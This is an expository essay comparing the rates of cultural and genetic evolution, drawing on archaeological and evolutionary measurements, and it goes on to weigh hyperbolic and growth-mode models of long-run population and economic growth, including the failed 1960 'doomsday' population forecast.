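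Delays in adopting technology have remained long even in the industrial era. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with wide variation and shorter delays for newer technologies. News of an invention usually arrived sooner, but knowing about it wasn't enough. To build railways, for example, a country also needed steel, capital, engineers and a reason to move goods.

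### The next slowest step

If a process has several steps, speeding up one of them helps only until another becomes the bottleneck. Suppose people need 100 years to develop a tool and 27 years to spread it. Making the spread instantaneous would cut the total by 21%, from 127 years to 100. Any further reduction would have to come from faster development.

European traders brought axes with small, rounded backs to North America in the seventeenth century. Over the eighteenth century, blacksmiths there gradually developed a heavier, flat-backed head that was easier to swing accurately and could double as a hammer. Boyd and colleagues say this modest improvement took at least a century to arise and spread. It required no genetic change, and smiths could see each other's axes, but people still had to discover the better shape.

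Their account of the ship's rudder shows how one part may not work well until others change. Medieval ships in the Mediterranean had large steering oars on their sides, one of which weighed 11 tonnes. Shipbuilders in the Baltic mounted the rudder on the stern with iron hinges, and Mediterranean builders had copied the idea by the fourteenth century. It worked badly on their ships at first because a rounded stern leaves turbulent water where the rudder sits. Over the next few centuries, builders added masts that helped with steering, straightened the sternpost and streamlined the hull. The development from steering oars to the modern rudder took more than 500 years.

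People can store more knowledge than any one person can read. Hawking calculated that someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to finish a national library. He concluded that people would have to specialise in ever narrower fields and that knowledge could not keep growing exponentially for long. Specialisation solves part of the problem because different people can read different books, but someone then has to bring together what the specialists know.

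The most serious objection to reading step 2 as a forecast is that the effect of removing a limit depends on the limits that remain. Culture removed the need to wait for births, and change eventually became much faster, but the remaining limits determined how much faster. The same is true of any later process that might remove a limit on culture. To estimate its effect, a forecaster would have to know which step is the next slowest and how fast it can go. The history of genes and culture provides no general answer to either question.

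### Whether culture still waits for genes

Genetic change could be one of the steps that remain, because people learn with brains that genes help to build. Step 3 of the argument holds only if the pace of genetic change no longer limits culture. Waring and Wood propose that this became true gradually. In their account, culture could at first grow only as genetic evolution increased the capacity to learn. Then the two reinforced each other, as useful knowledge favoured larger brains and longer lives, which allowed people to accumulate more knowledge. In the present stage, which they think humans entered recently, people often solve a problem through culture before genetic evolution can.

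*Humans might be making genetic evolution obsolete*, from Live Science, gives vaccines as an example. Without them, a population adapts to a virus as the more susceptible people die and the survivors have children. A vaccine can protect people within their own lifetimes. Caesarean sections also let mothers and babies survive births that would once have killed them, which weakens selection against the genes that made those births dangerous.

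But culture has also made some genetic evolution faster. For example, people started drinking milk, which then favoured genes for digesting it. In 2007, the anthropologist John Hawks and colleagues argued that human genetic adaptation had accelerated greatly over the last 40,000 years. They searched millions of points in the DNA of living people for variants that selection appeared to have spread recently. They found so many that, if adaptation had always been that fast, humans and chimpanzees would differ at implausibly many adaptive sites. They attributed the acceleration to larger populations, which produce more mutations, and to new diets, diseases and ways of life, which made different mutations useful.

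Such scans find recent selection more easily than old selection, which made the size of the acceleration uncertain. Ancient DNA offers a more direct test because researchers can follow a variant's frequency over time. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to Europe and parts of the Middle East in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, they used nearly 16,000 ancient genomes and more than 6,000 modern ones. They identified 479 variants under strong selection over the last 10,000 years, compared with about 21 in earlier ancient-DNA studies, and found that selection accelerated after farming began.

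This contradicts Hawking's statement that human DNA has not detectably changed through evolution in the last 10,000 years, and supports the direction, though not necessarily the size, of the change that Hawks and colleagues reported. Consistent selection accounted for only about 2% of the changes in gene frequency, and the rest came from migration, mixing between populations and chance. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) found only 31 clear signals among 7,244 individuals from five world regions. The two counts do not necessarily conflict, because a larger sample from one region can reveal weaker selection, but they show how much the total depends on the data and the method.

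So the pace of genetic evolution was not constant either, and culture was probably one reason it changed. This complicates the view that slow genetic evolution simply gave way to fast cultural evolution. But it does little to weaken step 2, because even strongly favoured genes generally take thousands of years to become common.

In a version of their theory published in *BioScience* in 2025, Waring and Wood make the larger claim that culture is overtaking genes as the main influence on human evolution, and that humans may be on the way to becoming parts of "superorganisms", somewhat as single cells became parts of bodies. Wood puts the first claim bluntly in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*: "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast". They are more cautious in their preprint, where they say that the transition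 is far from complete and that genes still have an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits.

The second half of the theory has drawn the stronger criticism. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that societies rarely reproduce, so they are not becoming individuals in the biological sense. A body or an ant colony can leave many offspring for selection to act on, whereas a society mostly grows or persists. He draws on the biologist Daniel McShea, who thinks that selection among whole societies is too slow and weak to build complex adaptations. The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that forager communities competed with few others and were replaced slowly, yet people seem to have adapted fairly quickly to new conditions.

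Sterelny accepts that cultural adaptation is fast but denies that competition between groups explains much of it. He also points out that people combine lessons from several teachers with their own experience, so a skill often has no clear line of descent. Without one, heritability and the strength of selection are hard to define, which makes the breeder's equation difficult to apply to culture. To find out how much faster culture changes, researchers therefore have to measure real objects over time, as the anthropologist Charles Perreault has done with pots, stone points and houses.

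## How much faster culture changes when it is measured

Most of the evidence that culture changes faster than bodies used to be examples, which can point either way. Perreault's *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) mentions Japanese swordsmiths, who followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and Darwin's finches in the Galápagos, whose bodies change from one year to the next. To find out what was typical, Perreault gathered hundreds of measurements of old artefacts and of animals and put them on one scale.

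### Darwins and haldanes

The scale needs a unit that works for both a beak and a clay pot. J. B. S. Haldane, who also worked out the cost of selection, proposed one in 1949 and called it the darwin. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.718, per million years:

rate in darwins = ln(x₂ / x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes of a trait at the start and the end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. Suppose the average arrowhead at a site grows from 50 to 55 millimetres in 200 years. Then ln(55/50) is 0.095, Δt is 0.0002, and the rate is about 477 darwins. Because the formula uses a ratio, a mouse and an elephant that both grow by 10% over the same period have the same rate.

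The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich named a second unit, the haldane, in 1993. It is a change of one standard deviation per generation, so it takes account of how much individuals vary and how quickly they breed. If the arrowheads' lengths have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, their average has moved by half a standard deviation. Over 200 years, or ten 20-year generations, that is a rate of 0.05 haldanes. But it isn't clear what a generation of arrowheads is. If toolmakers pass on the design every year, the rate is 0.0025 haldanes.

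Perreault chose darwins partly for this reason and partly because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations. Haldanes are also hard to use with fossils. Researchers can estimate an extinct animal's generation time from its body mass, but *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* points out that this is questionable when body size is the trait they are studying.

### Artefacts against animal bodies

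Perreault took 573 rates of change from archaeological studies, most of them North American. They describe changes in the length of stone and metal points, the thickness of cooking pots and window glass, the depth of pit houses and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates for animal bodies from earlier collections, which cover living populations and fossils. He left out laboratory animals and populations that people had disturbed.

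The artefacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187, but both groups varied enormously. The fastest artefacts, iron and steel points from Saskatchewan, reached 614,969 darwins, about twice the fastest animal rate. These averages are not a fair comparison, because many of the fossil rates cover very long periods, and the length of the period has a large effect on the rate. So he fitted a mixed model, a kind of regression that gives each series of measurements its own baseline, which keeps one much-studied pot or finch from dominating the result. The model gives a typical rate for any chosen interval:

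| Interval | Artefacts, in darwins | Change in size | Animal bodies, in darwins | Change in size | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 1% | 76,104 | 1% | 1 |
| One year | 21,989 | 2.2% | 14,707 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 349 | 42% | 61 | 6% | 5.7 |

The percentages come from multiplying the rate by the interval in millions of years and raising e to that power. For artefacts over 1,000 years, this gives e^0.349, or 1.42. Change can go in either direction, so a typical pot might become 42% thicker, or thinner by the same factor of 1.42.

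Artefacts therefore changed about 50% faster than bodies over a year and nearly six times as fast over 1,000 years. These differences are modest compared with Hawking's estimate that useful information accumulates at least a million times faster in books than in DNA. But Perreault measured only size, such as the length of arrowheads, so these rates leave out changes like hunters switching from bows to guns.

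He also thinks that archaeology misses some of the fastest cultural change. If the pots in a village suddenly look different, the villagers may have adopted a new style, or new people may have moved in. He used only cases in which the same population seemed to have stayed in place, which probably excluded some abrupt cultural changes. The animal rates overstate genetic change over short intervals, because an animal that eats better can grow larger without any change in its genes. Both problems would lead us to underestimate how much faster culture changes than genes do over short intervals.

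### Why rates fall as the interval grows

According to the same model, artefacts change about 63 times as fast when measured over one year as over 1,000 years, and animal bodies about 240 times as fast. Gingerich reported this pattern for animals in 1983, using data ranging from breeding experiments to fossils. The pattern also appears in genes. In *Time dependency of foamy virus evolutionary rate estimates*, Aiewsakun and Katzourakis (2015) describe how foamy viruses seem to evolve very slowly over long periods but about as fast as other RNA viruses over short ones.

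If a 5-centimetre arrowhead kept growing at the typical one-year rate for 1,000 years, it would be about 177,000 kilometres long, nearly half the distance to the Moon. Perreault gives two main reasons why this doesn't happen.

The first is averaging. Over a long period, a trait may change quickly, then slowly, and then go back to where it started. If pots become 10% thicker in one century and return to their original thickness in the next, the rate of change is high in each century but zero over the two centuries together.

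The second is that time can increase without limit but size can't. Arrowheads break if they are too long and don't kill if they are too short. Once a trait reaches the edge of the workable range, measuring over a longer period gives a lower rate, because the time increases but the total change doesn't.

The slope of the fitted line roughly indicates how strong these effects are. For artefacts, the typical rate is proportional to the interval raised to the power −0.6. The exponent would be 0 if a trait changed steadily in one direction. It would be −0.5 for a random walk, where the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. It would be close to −1 for a trait that only fluctuates around a fixed value. Artefact sizes therefore accumulated slightly less change over time than a random walk would, while animal bodies, with an exponent of about −0.8, were closer to fluctuating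 around a fixed value.

Some of the slope may come from the measurements themselves. *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* identifies uncertainty and error as possible key drivers of the apparent rise in rates towards the present. An error of 1 millimetre in the average length of a 50-millimetre arrowhead looks like a rate of nearly 20,000 darwins over one year, which is almost as high as the typical one-year rate. Over 1,000 years, the same error amounts to 20 darwins. Rates over very short intervals are therefore the least trustworthy. Plotting a ratio against its own denominator can also produce a downward slope by itself, as *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* mentions. Artefacts can still be compared with bodies over the same interval, as in the table, provided that the errors are similar in both.

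### Why the recent past looks fast

The interval effect can make change seem to accelerate when it didn't. Fewer old objects survive, so archaeologists usually have to compare older samples across longer gaps. Suppose an archaeologist compares early pots that are 1,000 years apart and later pots that are 50 years apart. With an exponent of −0.6, the later pots will seem to have changed six times as fast, even if the potters' habits never changed.

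In Perreault's data, rates centred on 100 years ago were typically about three times as high as rates centred on 10,000 years ago. Interval length alone would explain this if the older rates were measured over intervals about seven times as long, which is plausible for material of that age. He concludes that differences in measurement interval account for at least part of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record.

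This is a good reason to distrust an apparent acceleration in arrowheads or pots, but it doesn't show that culture never accelerates. To test for acceleration, researchers can keep the interval the same throughout. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measures how much the popularity of each opening move in the board game Go changed from one year to the next, starting in 1945. The pace rose steadily after the arrival of the internet, peaked briefly just after the program AlphaGo defeated a leading professional in 2016, and has since slowed. Because every interval is a year, shorter intervals can't explain the acceleration. But opening moves in one game are a very small part of culture, and extrapolating from the peak would have overestimated how fast they changed afterward.

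### From one decade to a thousand years

A forecaster who wants to know how much artefacts will change over the next 1,000 years may have good data only for the last ten. The horizon is 100 times as long as the period behind the rate. With an exponent of −0.6, the ten-year rate overstates the average rate over 1,000 years by a factor of

100^0.6 ≈ 16

The typical rate is about 5,500 darwins over ten years and 349 over 1,000. A forecaster who applies the ten-year rate to the next 1,000 years therefore uses a rate about sixteen times too high, and because growth compounds, the error in the forecast size is much larger. At 5,500 darwins, an arrowhead would become about 250 times as long in 1,000 years, whereas the typical change in the model is 42%. For a forecast of 100 years, the ten-year rate is about four times too high.

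The correction needed when projecting a hectic decade over the next millennium also applies in reverse. Someone who averages change over the last 1,000 years and expects the next decade to proceed at that rate will expect only a sixteenth of the change typical of a decade. This matters for the argument from genetic to cultural evolution, because people who doubt that change can be rapid often point to long averages. Even with no new process, a long average is a poor guide to what can happen in ten years.

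The exponent of −0.6 describes the sizes of artefacts and should not be assumed to hold for other quantities. A quantity that grows by 2% every year has the same rate, about 19,800 darwins, whether measured over one year or a hundred. Before applying any correction, a forecaster has to find out how the rate in that particular series varies with the measurement interval.

### Songs, novels, medical articles and cars

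Pots and arrowheads might be a poor guide to modern culture. In 2020, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues published a comparison based on more recent material. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists what they analysed:

- 17,094 songs from the American Billboard Hot 100 chart, 1960 to 2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, 1950 to 2010
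- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840 to 1890
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960 to 2008

The researchers used software to track many traits in each group, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars and grief as a topic in novels. They then compared the traits' rates of change with those of well-studied animals, including Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. According to Cosmos, they measured change in haldanes, which allow for variation within each population. On the whole, culture changed about as fast as the animals did.

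Leroi's explanation is that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same". Guitar rock goes out of fashion, starts to sound fresh again and returns to the charts, and then listeners tire of it. ZME Science reports that about a quarter of the cultural traits tended to return to an average, and that both cultural and animal change slowed over longer intervals. So the interval effect also appeared in a different kind of culture, measured in a different unit.

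The result is less surprising than it sounds because of which animals were compared. Biologists had studied these species because they hoped to see evolution happen within a few decades. Lambert and his colleagues regard these species' rates as close to the upper limit for animals, so a culture that changes as fast as the finches is not changing slowly.

According to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects to the difference in generation length. The animals breed about once a year, and he thinks the relevant comparison is with a species that breeds as slowly as humans do. A trait that moves by one standard deviation in 50 years has a rate of 0.02 haldanes with one-year generations and 0.4 with 20-year generations, so the choice of generation length can change the rate by a factor of 20 even when the measurements are the same.

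Leroi agreed that even the slowest cultural objects in the study evolve faster than human biology. But he defended the comparison with short-lived animals, because the "offspring" of a song are the songs it inspires, which take about a year to write, produce and release. Leroi's choice makes sense for finding out whether songs and finches change in similar ways, and Perreault's for finding out what humans gained by having culture, which is also what the argument from genes to culture is about.

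Perreault had made the per-generation comparison in 2012, counting a human generation as 20 years and leaving out the fossils. Artefacts changed faster over every interval, and his coefficients imply that they changed roughly 35 times as fast over one year. That figure is rough because one of the coefficients used to calculate it has a standard error several times its own size. Most of the difference comes from the choice of 20 years. Artefacts changed 1.5 times as fast per calendar year, and multiplying that by 20 gives 30.

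A larger gap in the 2020 study is that it leaves out computers and mobile phones, because the researchers couldn't get suitable data. Leroi told Inside Science that computers would "almost certainly" evolve very fast compared with living things. Kurzweil's doubling times for the computing speed that $1,000 buys, three years at first and one year by 2001, convert to roughly 231,000 and 693,000 darwins. The typical artefact in Perreault's model changes at about 1,400 darwins when measured over a century. Speed per dollar is a very different trait from the length of an arrowhead, and Kurzweil picked it because it had grown so fast. Still, a difference of more than a hundredfold suggests that culture has no single rate of change for forecasters to extrapolate.

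### How long a typical mammal would have needed

Culture let people live almost anywhere, an effect that comparisons of sizes or song styles leave out. Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, tried to measure it. Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* gives the human range as about 51 million square miles of land. Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain* adds that this is as much as all other mammals cover together, and twice as much as the grey wolf, the next most widespread species.

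He began with range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and combined them into genera, families and orders. For each group, he compared the area it occupied with its age, its number of species and how much its members differed in body mass. Older and more varied groups tend to occupy more land, so the relationships show how much evolution mammals typically go through to cover a given area. Based on these relationships, a typical group of mammals would have needed about 88 million years to cover an area as large as the human range, and would have split into some 2,200 species, not far from the number of living rodent species.

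Our species did it in about 300,000 years, and 88 million divided by 300,000 is about 300. This factor depends on the starting date. Counting from the spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago gives a factor of nearly 1,500. Earlier members of the human genus reached Asia nearly two million years ago, and if they had already done part of it, the factor could be below 50.

The estimate also assumes that humans without culture would have spread like an average mammal. An unusually clever or cooperative ape might have done better than average even if it learned little from others. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that the explanation could be cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some combination of these. The factor of 300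 measures how far humans departed from the mammalian pattern, not how much of that departure was due to culture.

The interval effect may also apply here. An average over tens of millions of years includes long periods when a group of mammals hardly spread, perhaps because an ocean or a competitor blocked it. During its fastest 300,000 years, the group could have spread much faster than that average.

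Other evidence makes culture a plausible explanation for much of the gap. Perreault also compared the ranges of mammal species with the territories of cultural groups, and found that people specialise locally although the species lives everywhere. Kalahari hunter-gatherers and Greenland Inuit might not survive long in each other's environments. *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures* puts the average range of a mammal species at nearly 250 times that of a group sharing a language and ethnicity. If general intelligence alone explained how widely humans live, local knowledge should matter much less than it seems to.

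### Why the answers run from 1 to 300

Perreault's first study and the one by Lambert and his colleagues disagree less than they seem to. In Perreault's model, artefacts change about three times as fast as typical animal bodies over 50 years, which is roughly the span of the modern data. Lambert and his colleagues chose animals that evolve unusually fast, which could easily remove that difference. They also studied songs and novels, where old fashions return, and counted generations differently.

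The factor of 300 compares how long two processes take to reach the same result, whereas the factor of six compares how far they get in the same time. At steady speeds the two ratios would be equal, since a car that is six times as fast as another needs a sixth of the time to cover the same distance. The ratios differ when change slows down over longer intervals.

In the 2012 figures, artefacts typically change by 42% in 1,000 years, and animal bodies by 6%. On the fitted line for animals, accumulated change (as a logarithm) grows only with the interval raised to the power 0.2, so bodies would need about 4.6 million years to change by 42%. Culture is therefore six times as fast if we compare the logarithm of the change over 1,000 years, but 4,600 times as fast if we compare the time taken to change by 42%. Bodies need about seven years to change by 2.2%, which artefacts typically do in one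 year.

The long figure depends heavily on the difference between the two slopes. Changing that difference by one standard error, while keeping the 1,000-year rates fixed, puts the figure anywhere between about 1 million and nearly 50 million years. The right measure of culture's lead depends on the question. Use of the ratio of rates suits a question about how different tools will be in 1,000 years, while the ratio of times suits one about how soon a species can adapt to the Arctic.

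## Whether human growth has sped up in jumps

Step 3 of the argument holds that the rate of an old process doesn't bound the rate of a new one. The shift from genes to culture is only one test of it. People have since changed how they make a living at least twice, first by farming and then by industrialising. Both changes happened within culture, so they are more relevant to forecasting this century. If economic growth sped up abruptly each time, they support step 3. But some economists think growth had been speeding up gradually all along, in which case the speed-up needed no new process.

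### Three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes the last two million years as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the human economy grew at a roughly steady rate. His main source was De Long (1998), who had estimated world output back to one million BC. Most people lived near subsistence until the last few centuries, so De Long could estimate early output mainly from population. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates and worked with 54 data points.

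He then looked for the combination of exponential curves that came closest to the data, measuring errors in the logarithm of output so that a 10% error counted the same in the Stone Age as in 1990. This was the fit he preferred in the version of May 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

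A new mode can grow unnoticed for a long time. Suppose an old sector with an output of 1,000 doubles every 900 years, and a new sector with an output of 1 doubles every 15. At first the whole economy grows by about 0.08% a year. After a century it still grows by less than 0.5%, but after 150 years it grows by 2.2% and after 200 by more than 4%, even though each sector's growth rate has stayed the same. Hanson saw a possible real example in scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double.

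The late date for industry comes from the way he combined the modes:

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. If a is 1, the outputs add up, and a larger a makes the switch more abrupt. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry, so industry took over very slowly. The fitted doubling time for industry was 6.3 years, which means growth of about 12% a year, a rate the world economy has never reached. When Hanson added exponentials instead, the doubling time for industry was 15 years, but he needed a fourth mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, that was hard to interpret.

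### How far two jumps can take a forecast

By these figures, farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Hanson also counted the step from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations as a jump. If another jump resembled these earlier ones, as he assumed, the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson says that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of "days, not years" sometime in the next century.

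The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is too narrow even if he is right that the jumps are alike. If the ratios between modes are independent draws from one distribution, a third draw has only a one in three chance of falling between the first two. If the brain figure counts as a third draw, the next draw has a one in two chance of falling within the range of the first three. There may also be no next jump, since the economy could be near its fastest possible growth.

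Hanson concluded that his estimates of timing were less reliable than his estimates of growth rates. Hunting accounted for 8.9 doublings of output and farming for 7.6. Industry had already produced more than 9.2, so by this count the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting doublings moved the dates to 2067 and 2075. Hanson also ran a hindcast, using only data up to 1900 to predict how much output would grow by 2000. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth and the simple sum predicted 35-fold, while output actually grew 37-fold.

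World output has since grown more slowly than the models predicted. Hanson's preferred model implies growth by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, and the simple sum implies about 2.4. Output doubled over that period, according to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Two decades are a short test, but they show no sign of growth approaching a 6.3-year doubling time.

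The jump to farming is the less certain of the two. The doubling time for hunting depends on three rough population estimates: 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC and four million by 10,000 BC. Nobody knows whether growth between those dates was steady. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough guide to population. It found that early farming societies in Europe grew at the same rate as foraging societies in North America at the time, which challenges the idea that farming sped up growth at all. The comparison isn't decisive, because foragers in thinly settled North America may have had room to spread that people in Europe lacked. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* quotes a report that many archaeologists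 now attribute apparent "revolutions" to gaps in the record or to changing conditions.

### More people, more ideas, more people

The rival reading explains the acceleration without jumps. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses a two-part feedback loop to explain why population growth sped up.

The first part is the idea, associated with Thomas Malthus, that technology limits population. Output is A × pᵅ, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. When people have more than they need to live on, their numbers grow until the surplus is gone. A 1% improvement in technology therefore eventually supports 1/(1 − α)% more people, or 3% more if α is two thirds.

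The second part is about where technology comes from. Kremer assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. An idea costs no more to invent if a billion people use it than if a thousand do. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many useful ideas, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Putting the two parts together gives

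dp/dt = c × p²

where c is a constant. The growth rate is c × p, so it rises in step with population, and the number of people added each year rises with the square of population.

Under this equation, the population p becomes infinite at a finite date. The rate of change of 1/p is −(dp/dt)/p², and substituting the equation above gives −c. So 1/p falls by c every year until it reaches zero, when p becomes infinite. Starting from a population p₀, this takes 1/(c × p₀) years.

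In one of Kremer's regressions, the growth rate rises by 0.524 percentage points for each additional billion people. If growth followed this pattern, a population of one billion would become infinite in 191 years. It would reach two billion after about 95 years, four billion about 48 years later, and eight billion about 24 years after that. Each doubling would take half as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into the 191 years. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long, so the population never becomes infinite.

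This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If the growth rate is proportional to the level raised to any power B above zero, the time left until that date is 1/(B × the current growth rate).

Kremer's data fit this pattern over long periods. By his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. He also compared regions that had no contact with each other before 1500. Those with more land, and so more people initially, had faster technological change, as his model predicts.

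### The forecast for Friday, 13 November 2026

Three researchers at the University of Illinois had fitted a curve of this kind more than thirty years earlier. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a forecast in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They argued that most animals compete with their own kind, so crowding slows their growth, whereas people can communicate and work together against nature. A larger human population might then grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted

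N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is population and t is the year. The fitted values differed from the estimates by about 7% on average, and the standard error on the final date was 5.5 years.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the evidence of their own time. They wrote that people would be squeezed to death rather than starve, because technology had always kept up with population growth. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported the equations as serious, while Kremer assumes that the conclusion was a joke. The date depended on population growing as it had for two thousand years, and the three researchers wanted governments to prevent that by bringing the average family down to just over two children.

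The formula gives the following values, set here beside United Nations estimates:

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | +12% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +55% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | +237% |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the curve predicted. In 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, notes that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. The curve overtook the real population soon afterwards, and the error then grew rapidly. For the start of 2026, the formula gives 205 billion people, about 25 times the actual number.

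A constant growth rate would have predicted population after 1960 better than the hyperbolic curve did, even though the curve stayed within 12% for forty years. According to Kremer's table, population grew by 1.8% a year in the 1950s. Continuing at that rate from 1960 gives 4.0 billion in 1975, 6.3 billion in 2000 and 9.0 billion in 2020. The first two are within about 3% of the actual figures and the third is 14% too high. The 1960 curve differed in predicting that growth would keep speeding up, and that prediction failed almost at once. The curve required growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.0% in the 1960s and was down to about 1% when Roodman wrote. The curve stayed close to the actual population for so long because growth in the 1960s and 1970s was faster than it required, which put the actual population ahead of the curve, and the curve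 took decades to catch up.

The forecast failed because people had fewer children. Roodman cites United Nations figures showing that the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Families shrank while incomes rose, which doesn't fit well with what *End of the world in 2026?* suggests, that the model failed because it left out finite resources. Kremer expected growth to slow because people above a certain income tend to have fewer children. Roodman mentions a related explanation by the economist Oded Galor, that better technology makes education more valuable, so parents choose to invest more in fewer children. In both explanations, technology kept improving but no longer led to more people, so one half of the feedback loop stopped working.

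Population could not have followed the curve much longer even without this change. The countries with the highest birth rates have around 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, which would limit growth to about 5% a year even if nobody died. The curve required faster growth than that from 2007 on. Births limit how fast a population can grow, just as they limit how fast a gene can spread.

This failure also supports step 3, because the old pattern stopped being informative when the process behind population growth changed. In this case, though, the change slowed growth.

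### Output in place of population

Economic output doesn't have the same limit, because machines and ideas can accumulate without births. Roodman therefore fitted a hyperbolic model to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model treats history as one of many possible paths. It adds random shocks at every moment, so an epidemic in one century affects all later ones. Most of the actual figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from the previous figure.

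The exponent B is estimated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises its growth rate by about 46%. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that this never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹ under the model. That chance assumes the model is right, which is far less certain. Roodman says the projection conflicts with the laws of physics. He reads it as a sign that output may increase greatly, most plausibly through AI, or that the world economy could collapse by destroying something it depends on.

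The formula for the time left gives a check on the date. If shocks are ignored, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019. Output that doubles in 19 years grows by about 3.7% a year, which would put the explosion about 50 years away with the same exponent. So by 2019 the economy was already growing well below the fitted trend, much as population was by the 1990s.

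Roodman's defence is that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. In the standard models, if output can increase every input, including technology, growth is hardly ever constant unless the economist assumes it. Yet output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that steady population growth could explain this, but Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. He thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from acceleration or the beginning of a slowdown, and theory alone isn't enough to determine which.

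### What the early figures can settle

Choosing between jumps and a continuous acceleration requires knowing how fast the economy grew before about 1500, and the evidence for that is poor. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer's source was a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Roodman worked, quotes McEvedy and Jones on their own numbers: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

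The main data sets also overlap, so studies that agree may be repeating the same guesses. De Long used Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used De Long's. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) adds that Angus Maddison, who compiled the best-known historical series on output, also drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500. However, Kremer found the same pattern in three other sets of population estimates.

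A small error can be enough to remove the acceleration. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500:

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time before AD 1 | Doubling time from AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | about 1,850 years | about 1,130 years |
| 255 million (1.5 times as many) | about 1,670 years | about 2,030 years |

With the higher figure, growth slowed after AD 1. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who otherwise criticized Garfinkel's paper, agreed that errors of this size were easily possible.

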